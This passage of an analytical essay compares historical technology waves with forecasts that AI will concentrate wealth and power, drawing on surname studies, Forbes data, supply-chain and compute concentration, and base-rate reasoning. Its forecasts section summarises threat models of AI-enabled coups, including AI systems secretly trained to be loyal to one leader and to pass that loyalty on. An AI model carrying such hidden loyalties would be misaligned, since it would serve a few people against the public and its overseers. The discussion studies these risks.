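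These interpretations are speculative, and it is hard to judge how secure a ruling group felt without looking at what it did next. If they are right, new technology spread earliest where the people in power thought they could survive it, so the early adopters make it look safer for elites than it was. Britain's landowners kept their power for about a century after industrialization began to affect politics. In Russia, where the elite had resisted industrialization, the monarchy and the nobility lost their power and property in 1917.

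### Rare surnames

Studies of surnames find much slower turnover than lists of millionaires do. Most people with a rare surname today are probably related to the few who had it in the 1870s. For a rare surname whose holders were rich then, a researcher can compare the average wealth of the two groups without tracing family trees.

The economic historians Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins tracked the average wealth of surnames across generations using English and Welsh probates from 1858 to 2012. The surnames that were wealthiest among people who died between 1858 and 1887 were still the wealthiest among people who died between 1999 and 2012. The elasticity of wealth between generations was about 0.75, so 10 percent higher average wealth for a surname in one generation predicted about 7.5 percent higher average wealth in the next.

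Comparisons of individual parents and children give much lower figures. Clark and Cummins explain the gap with a simple model:

wealth = x + u, and the child's x = b × the parent's x + chance

Wealth here is on a logarithmic scale. x stands for whatever families pass on reliably, such as skills and connections, and u for luck that the next generation does not inherit. Suppose b is 0.75 and luck accounts for a third of the variance in wealth. Comparing parents with their children then gives an estimate of b of 0.75 × 2/3, or 0.5. Averaging over everyone with the same surname cancels most of the luck, so the estimate is close to 0.75.

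The gap matters more over several generations. If a group has a thousand times the typical wealth, its descendants four generations later have about 1.5 times the typical wealth with an elasticity of 0.5, and about nine times with an elasticity of 0.75.

Even with 0.75, the group falls from 1,000 to 178 times the typical wealth in one generation. It would quickly drop off any list of the richest people while staying rich for more than a century. Fast turnover on rich lists and slow turnover among surnames can therefore both be real.

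The intergenerational elasticity was about the same in every period, although steam, electricity and computers changed the economy at different times. If each technology wave had replaced the families at the top, the elasticity should have fallen at least once. But surname averages may make the typical family's position look more stable than it is, because people who share a rare surname may also share a region or religion, and the averages include those effects. They also include families that were merely comfortable, and such families can remain comfortable for a century without holding power.

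### After revolution and emancipation

Surname studies cannot easily separate inherited money from inherited skills and connections. Governments have sometimes taken the money away, which provides a test. In China, the Communist Party seized landlords' property around 1950, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–1976 it also closed schools and universities. Alberto Alesina and four colleagues used historical land records and modern surveys to compare the grandchildren of the old elite with other people. The old elite's advantage disappeared for a generation, but the grandchildren now earn about 16 percent more than other people and have about 11 percent more years of schooling.

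The American Civil War destroyed the wealth that Southern households held in slaves. Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson compared white Southern households that were equally rich in 1860 but owned different numbers of slaves. Those with more slaves had lost much more wealth by 1870. Their sons had almost caught up with the other households' sons by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940. Marriage and connections to other elite families seem to have helped more than business skills. In China, by contrast, families seem to have passed on values and skills as well as connections.

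These studies measure recovery against different groups. The Chinese grandchildren have 16 percent more income than ordinary people, which does not make them an elite. The Southern grandsons caught up with families that had started out equally rich, but this does not show how either group compared with the rest of the country.

In China, the landlords' descendants regained some of their economic advantage, but the Communist Party kept control of the government, so turnover in the political elite was almost complete. In the American South, white landowners kept their land, and by the early twentieth century Southern states had stopped most Black citizens from voting. In *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) use the South as an example of an elite keeping its real power after the formal rules change. They call one version of this "captured democracy",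 in which elections continue but economic institutions still favor the elite.

### The richest Americans

In the digital era, turnover among the richest Americans has been fast. *Forbes* has listed the 400 richest since 1982, and only 34 of the people on the first list were still listed in 2014. Many had died, and others had stayed rich but fallen below the minimum needed to make the list. That minimum rose from $75 million in 1982 to $3.8 billion in 2025.

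Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh found that the share of the *Forbes* 400 who had started their own businesses rose from 40 percent in 1982 to 69 percent in 2011, while the share who had grown up in wealthy families fell from 60 to 32 percent. Recent *Forbes* lists also class about two thirds as self-made. But the share who had grown up poor stayed at about 20 percent, and most of the increase in founders came from people whose families had some money.

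Technology explains much of the change. In 1982, about 23 percent of the fortunes on the list came from oil and about 3 percent from technology. In 2025, eight of the ten richest people on the list had made their money from software, computers or the internet.

Turnover has not spread wealth more widely. The Forbes 400 were worth $92 billion in 1982 and $6.6 trillion in 2025, and their share of all American household wealth rose from about 1 percent to nearly 4 percent. New fortunes can increase concentration even when existing ones don't grow. Suppose the four richest people have $10, $8, $6 and $4 billion, a total of $28 billion. If a newcomer makes $12 billion, the person with $4 billion drops out of the top four and the group's total rises to $36 billion. The economist Matthieu Gomez calculated that such displacement accounts for more than half of the rise in top wealth inequality in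 the United States since the 1980s.

Over the past century, the share of wealth held by the richest Americans fell and then rose. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the top 0.1 percent held about 25 percent of wealth in 1929, 7 percent in 1978 and 22 percent in 2012. Other economists, who assume that the rich earn different returns on their assets, put the recent figure closer to 15 percent. The Federal Reserve's data begin in 1989, when the top 1 percent held about 23 percent. That share had reached almost 32 percent by the third quarter of 2025, the highest on record at the time.

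In Britain, the top 1 percent's share of wealth fell below 20 percent in the 1980s and has risen only slightly since. Britain and the United States adopted computers and the internet at about the same time, so these technologies alone cannot explain the American rise. However, many of the largest technology companies are American, and so are most of their founders.

### Whether old capital keeps its owners in power

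Some writers on AI argue from the decline of Britain's landed aristocracy that owning today's capital will not secure power in a new economic order. When the industrial revolution began, landowners held much of Britain's capital and controlled its government, but within two centuries they had little power as a class. These writers expect the new economy to need new kinds of capital, and much of the growth to go to firms in which the old owners have no shares. Even where the old owners do have shares, the writers expect managers to know far more about the business than they do.

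Newcomers who keep taking part of the growth eventually dilute the old owners' share of capital, but this may take far too long to matter if they take only a little. Suppose the original owners start with all the capital, and newcomers take half of the growth each time the economy doubles. The original owners' share falls to 75 percent after one doubling and 24 percent after five. If newcomers take only 1 percent of the growth, the original owners still have 97.5 percent after five doublings, and it takes about 138 doublings for their share to fall to half.

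The British record partly supports the argument. Landowners kept becoming millionaires at about the same rate until 1900, but growth created so many business fortunes that landowners became a minority of the rich. Similarly, newcomers replaced most of the Americans on the 1982 *Forbes* list, even though the people on it could have bought shares in almost any listed company.

But the argument considers only the old elite that lost. London's merchants and bankers also had capital before the industrial revolution, and they prospered during it. They could move their money more easily than a duke could sell land in a family settlement. Most of today's great fortunes are in shares, which are even easier to sell. Some landowners also adapted, and by 1896 a quarter of all peers were company directors.

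The largest losses came when governments took wealth directly, through emancipation in the American South, land reform in China and inheritance taxes in Britain, where the top rate reached 80 percent. These losses were different from slow dilution, and owning the right kind of new capital would not have prevented them.

Families that kept their wealth did not necessarily keep their power either. Rubinstein describes the Duke of Westminster as still the richest man in Britain in the late 1990s, worth an estimated £4 billion, mostly because his family's once almost worthless fields had become Mayfair and other expensive parts of London. But his hereditary seat in the House of Lords gave him only one vote, in a chamber that could delay most laws for a year.

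## Forecasts of AI-driven concentration set against the record

Most people who forecast that AI will concentrate power argue that earlier technologies always left rulers and employers dependent on large numbers of people, and that AI may end this dependence. Their forecasts do not extend a historical trend. If they are right, the effect of steam or electricity on the number of centers of power is a poor guide to the effect of AI.

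### How much the forecasts rely on history

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI research organization Forethought, wrote *Extreme power concentration* for the career advice group 80,000 Hours. She worries that a handful of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future. They might use AI systems to seize a government, grow so rich that governments hardly matter, or leave the public too confused to organize against them. She thinks a combination of these is the most dangerous.

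Hadshar draws on history only briefly, writing that the printing press shifted power from the Church toward city merchants and factory machines shifted it from landowners to capitalists. Neither example fits the record very well, since princes took much of what the Church lost, and Britain's landowners kept their political power for about a century after industry began to affect politics. But her forecast doesn't depend on these cases. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she expects concentration "way more extreme than anything we've seen in the past". If AI stopped improving now, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range.

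Tom Davidson, also at Forethought, and his co-authors study one of Hadshar's routes, a coup. A coup now needs many people to take part and many more to stand aside, and AI systems might replace both groups. In Hadshar's examples, a head of state orders engineers to train military AI systems to obey him instead of the law, or the head of an AI company secretly makes its systems loyal to himself and has each generation pass that loyalty on. 80,000 Hours mentions cases in which a few battalions took over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene, although coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Introducing its interview with Davidson, *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, the 80,000 Hours podcast team argues more broadly that industrialization let democracy flourish because countries needed educated and informed citizens, and that AI will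 reverse this.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that needs no coup. They argue from history that institutions have served people because states needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Following Tilly, they credit this need with encouraging public schools and wider political rights. Their examples include South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education about two generations before democracy arrived. They contrast these countries with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and can ignore their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave in the same way. This is not quite a forecast of concentration, because people could also lose power to many AI systems that no person controls, without the number of centers falling.

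*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) makes the most explicit case that AI differs from earlier technologies. Carvalho suggests that earlier rounds of automation may not be the best guide to the catastrophe he describes, which he considers a tail risk. He thinks AI differs from them in four ways: it automates thinking instead of physical work, one system can do a very wide range of tasks, a company can sell it worldwide from one place, and governments treat it as a matter of national security. He writes that the industrial revolution came nowhere near such a general-purpose technology, by which he means a single machine that can do many tasks. Economists use a much looser definition, under which the steam engine is a leading example.

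Carvalho considers the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent. He also mentions the samurai, whose swordsmanship was little use against conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Colonial conquest is the most alarming precedent he could have chosen, since it ended the independence of nearly all of Africa's polities within a few decades. But part of that conquest was later reversed, plausibly because industry spread to more countries and colonized people could resist. The comparison fits only if the leaders in AI can keep their advantage longer than the colonial powers did.

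Ben Garfinkel's pessimistic forecast for democracy relies on history more than the others do. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Other trends have reversed after a similar time. Democracy in ancient Greece faded after a few centuries, and European witch-hunting, which spread in the sixteenth century, had nearly vanished by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel estimated about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, assuming people and states still exist. A reader objected that a few examples can't show how often such trends reverse, and Garfinkel agreed that a database of past trends would help.

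The record of early councils also weakens Garfinkel's starting point. Councils helped govern about half of the local communities in Stasavage's sample, so dictatorship was normal for states but not for human government in general. Garfinkel also argues, like the rest of these forecasters, that elites accepted democracy partly because industrial economies made ordinary people valuable as workers and dangerous as opponents, and that automation would undo both.

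### Labor and consent

Large projects need the cooperation of many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. People who can refuse to cooperate have some influence over what their employers and rulers do. If AI systems could do all of this work, their refusal would not hinder the people in charge.

There is good evidence that earlier technologies did not make workers unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received around 60 percent of American national income for over a century, through the spread of electricity and computers. The share has fallen somewhat in recent decades, as the research on superstar firms describes, but most income still goes to workers. Those technologies shifted people into work that machines could not do.

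The link between needing people and sharing power is weaker. Some of the evidence supports it. Premodern rulers were found to be more autocratic when they did not depend on broad taxes, and Chinese local governments with better surveillance were found to provide fewer public goods. These findings compare rulers who needed more consent with rulers who needed less, so the forecasters are partly extending a pattern in the record. But they extend it far beyond any observed case, to rulers who need no soldiers, police or clerks. Even a ruler with plenty of oil needs these people.

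Other evidence counts against the idea that people gain power when rulers need their labor. Medieval lords depended on peasants' labor far more than modern governments depend on any one group, and they gave most peasants no say in government. Hadshar describes labor as a valuable good that nobody can take away from its owner, but slaveholders in the American South took it from enslaved people for generations. Stalin and Hitler needed millions of workers and soldiers and got them without free elections. People whose labor is needed gain power only if they can withhold it, and for that they need to organize, leave or fight back.

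People can also keep their rights without doing useful work. Retired people vote, and governments take care not to anger them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one after becoming rich from it. A defender of the argument can reply that working people still run the courts, police and armies that protect retired people's votes, including in Norway. That may be true, but it makes the argument harder to test, because every existing democracy depends on human labor.

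Much also depends on whether automation is complete. Suppose a state needs 100 kinds of work and will collapse if any one of them stops. If AI does 95 of them, the people doing the other five can still bring the state down by striking. They would have more influence than before, because they would be harder to replace and fewer people would need to agree to strike. Everyone else would have lost their influence, so a ruler might share power with a small group of indispensable technicians and ignore the public. Most people could therefore lose their influence well before AI can do everything, but power would not necessarily pass to one person.

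Nobody knows when full automation will come, if it does. In the survey 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to do all human tasks by 2047 and all human occupations by 2116. A 69-year gap between such similar questions suggests the answers are not very reliable. Several heads of AI companies expect AI to match people at most tasks within a few years.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that forecasts of gradual change leave out the public's response. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. He expects people to act on what they think AI will do, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Serious conflict over AI could therefore begin before AI has replaced most workers, while strikes and protests can still hurt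 those in charge.

Kulveit and colleagues' partial answer is that those who resist lose out to competitors. A company that keeps its human staff loses customers, and a country that does so falls behind its rivals. Russia's experience partly supports this, since its rulers stopped resisting railways after losing the Crimean War. But they had held out for decades, and a delay of even a few years could matter a lot if AI is advancing quickly.

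### Which old mechanisms still apply

High fixed costs should favor large AI companies for the same reason they favored large bakeries and meatpackers. A developer pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and very few companies can match that. American industries that spent more on research and information technology also became more concentrated in the twentieth century. But most of the giant companies formed in the merger wave of 1895–1904 soon lost ground to new competitors, so high costs do not guarantee that today's leaders will stay ahead.

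Imitation should also continue to matter, as Hanson argued it did for farming and industry. Ding's work suggests that the country that spreads AI through its whole economy may benefit most, whether or not it invents the best models. But his theory depends on a shortage of engineers who can adapt new machines to local needs, and AI systems could do some of that work. If so, countries with few engineers might catch up sooner, or the leading country might pull further ahead before they can.

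Taagepera's explanation for the growth of empires applies only in part to AI. Messages have been almost instantaneous since the telegraph, so AI can hardly make them faster, but it could ease the problem of trusting distant governors. Human officials can build their own followings or refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials would do neither if their ruler could control them. That is a big assumption, and 80,000 Hours notes that people who want to seize power may hesitate to use systems that could turn on them.

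Death has also long limited rulers' power. Taagepera found that empires grew larger over time but did not last any longer. Hadshar thinks a government run by AI could preserve one leader's values permanently. Earlier technologies let rulers govern more people but did not comparably extend how long a ruler's aims could last.

### The AI supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to measure market concentration at each step in making and running AI systems. A monopoly scores 10,000 on the index, and American regulators consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of suppliers.

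| Step | Counted by | Largest share | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of advanced models | Firm | 19% | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Firm | Top three: 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Firm | Top three: 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firm | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Firm | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced lithography | Firm | 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
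| Rare-earth processing | Country | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | Country | 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Packaging joins a chip's processor to its memory, and lithography prints the circuits. Gallium is a metal that some chips need. Where a source does not list small suppliers separately, Akimitsu leaves out their squared shares, so some effective numbers are slightly too high.

He concludes that concentration rises steadily from finished models back to raw materials, and that public debate has focused on the least concentrated step. This holds for the steps he counts by firm. The comparison with minerals is less fair because he counts those by country, and several companies may operate in one country. Advanced models are also highly concentrated when counted by their developers' nationality. That index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to a drop from 3.4 to 1.8 in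 the effective number of countries, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models through July. In 2025, Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models in the data and American ones released 68.

The figure for model use also comes from a single source, OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many models. Chinese models handled about 66 percent of its traffic in July 2026. These data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, although OpenAI has about a billion users. American firms lead in revenue, however. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

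A monopoly over a cheap input can be powerful without making anything expensive. In Akimitsu's framework, for small price changes,

percentage change in a product's cost = θ × percentage change in the input's price

where θ is the input's share of the product's cost. Suppose gallium accounts for 0.01 percent of the cost of a chip. Even if its price rises tenfold, the chip costs only about 0.09 percent more. But if the supplier stops selling gallium altogether, nobody can make the chip. China required licenses for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

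Different countries hold these monopolies, so together they do not form one center of power. Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company makes the lithography machines, and China refines most of the minerals. Each can disrupt the industry, but none can run it alone. Hanson cited this kind of mutual dependence as a reason industrial pioneers could not displace their neighbors. But the dependence may not last. China refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt but holds only 1.3 percent of the reserves, so it built this position through investment, and Akimitsu argues that other countries could build refineries too. That would take years, and it would make each country less vulnerable to the others.

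### Who has the computing power

Computing power may be a better measure of who can use AI on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Those shares put the effective number of countries between 1.8 and 1.9, depending on how the other 18 percent is divided. Even in 1945, when the United States was at its strongest, no country held such a large share of world output or of the index of national capability.

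That comparison exaggerates how unusual AI is, because pioneers usually hold most of a new technology at first. Britain probably had a larger share of the world's steam engines in 1800 than the United States now has of compute, but its share of world manufacturing never went much above 23 percent. The American share of compute would break with the past if it lasted while AI spread through the world economy.

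So far, China is struggling to catch up in chips. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory.

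American export controls explain part of this gap, so its causes are political as well as technological. Smuggling has narrowed the gap. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Ownership of AI compute is also becoming more concentrated among firms. Epoch AI calculated from data on chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. The developers of the leading models are more evenly matched.

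| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The effective number of developers in this group is 4.5 out of a possible 5, so none of them dominates the others. Epoch AI also found that the leading developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, though OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be adding it faster than the industry as a whole. Both companies rent nearly all their chips, which makes it harder to say who counts as a center of power. A developer that rents its chips depends on the cloud company that owns them, and a government can overrule both.

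### Open models and competition

The strongest argument that AI will disperse power is that competitors quickly copy new capabilities. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best of these were about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025. Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These gaps are much shorter than Britain's industrial lead, which lasted for generations.

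The gap seems to be larger for hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute estimated it at four to seven months in August, and Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October. These tests measure a narrower ability than the earlier ones, so they do not show that open models are falling further behind. The open models are still very capable. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, created working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet delivered to users.

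In 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Hadshar accepts that competition could spread AI widely. She adds that the feedback from AI systems improving AI research may be weak, which would let slower companies catch up. She also says that voters and the media will defend their own power if they can see what is happening.

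A short delay can still mean a large gap. A rival four months behind has 79 percent of the leader's capability if that capability doubles every year, but only 6 percent if it doubles every month. Hadshar's worst cases involve an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating rate, and four months could then be decisive. Developers also use some models internally without releasing them, so rivals may be further behind the best systems than these comparisons suggest.

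Equal access to a model does not give people equal power either. Someone with 100 chips and a company with a million can download the same model, but the company can run ten thousand times as many copies. In the industrial era, a rich factory owner had to find and train people and persuade them to work. A rich owner can buy AI workers much more directly, so Hadshar expects wealth and power to reinforce each other more strongly than before.

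She also considers whether one country could outgrow all the others combined. Suppose it starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. Its share would reach half after about five years and 99 percent after about 24. No country has ever grown so much faster than the rest of the world for so long. The leader would have to keep its AI from everyone else for decades. Others can copy it within months, which is strong evidence against that, at least at the current pace of progress.

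However, competition among AI companies does not rebut the argument about labor. Carvalho describes three ways in which AI could magnify inequality. Only the first, the growth of giant AI companies, depends on how easily rivals can catch up. In the second, elites stop supporting schools and democratic institutions because they no longer need the public. In the third, people learn fewer skills because AI is better at most tasks, and so become less productive. Even with hundreds of competing AI companies and nearly two hundred states, most people could have no influence over any of them.

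### What a handful of waves can prove

Suppose someone ranks three technology waves by how much each concentrated power and finds that each did so more than the last. Three waves can come in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and only one rises throughout, so a random order would show this pattern one time in six. With four waves the chance is one in 24, and with six it is one in 720.

Six waves in rising order would therefore be strong evidence. Usable evidence about power exists for six waves, from farming to digital technology, but nobody has measured them all in the same way, and the available records do not show a rising order. A historian can also choose between absolute falls in the number of independent centers of power, proportional falls and falls per century. If these three measures varied independently, at least one of them would show three waves in rising order by chance 42 percent of the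 time, since 1 − (5/6)³ = 0.42. Real measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still higher than the one-in-six chance for a single measure.

With so few cases, one doubtful classification can change a forecast a lot. A common way to estimate the chance that something will happen again is Laplace's rule:

chance = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

where n is the number of past cases and k is the number in which it happened. If three of six waves concentrated power, the rule gives AI a 50 percent chance of doing so. If four did, it gives 63 percent. Iron could go either way, because it may have broken up the bronze kingdoms and then helped Assyria and Persia to build larger empires.

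The base rate for an unprecedented outcome is lower. If AI were a seventh wave like the other six, each of the seven would be equally likely to concentrate power the most, so AI's chance of doing so would be one in seven, or 14 percent, whatever order the first six came in.

Hadshar and Carvalho would reject this calculation because they do not think AI is like the other six. Someone unsure whether they are right can combine the two views:

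P = w × P(new) + (1 − w) × P(old)

where w is the chance that AI really does break with the past, and P(new) and P(old) are the chances of record concentration with and without a break. Suppose w is 30 percent, P(new) is 70 percent and P(old) is 14 percent. P is then 31 percent. Doubling the historical base rate to 28 percent raises P to 41 percent, while doubling w to 60 percent raises it to 48 percent. With these invented numbers, two people who agree completely about steam and electricity could still give very different forecasts for AI.

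More research on earlier waves would improve the estimate of P(old) but would help little with w. Estimating w requires evidence about AI itself, especially whether governments, armies and employers are starting to need fewer people. Labor's share of national income is one of the few relevant measures with a century of data, but it would not show that a government had replaced its police and soldiers, because they are a small part of any economy.
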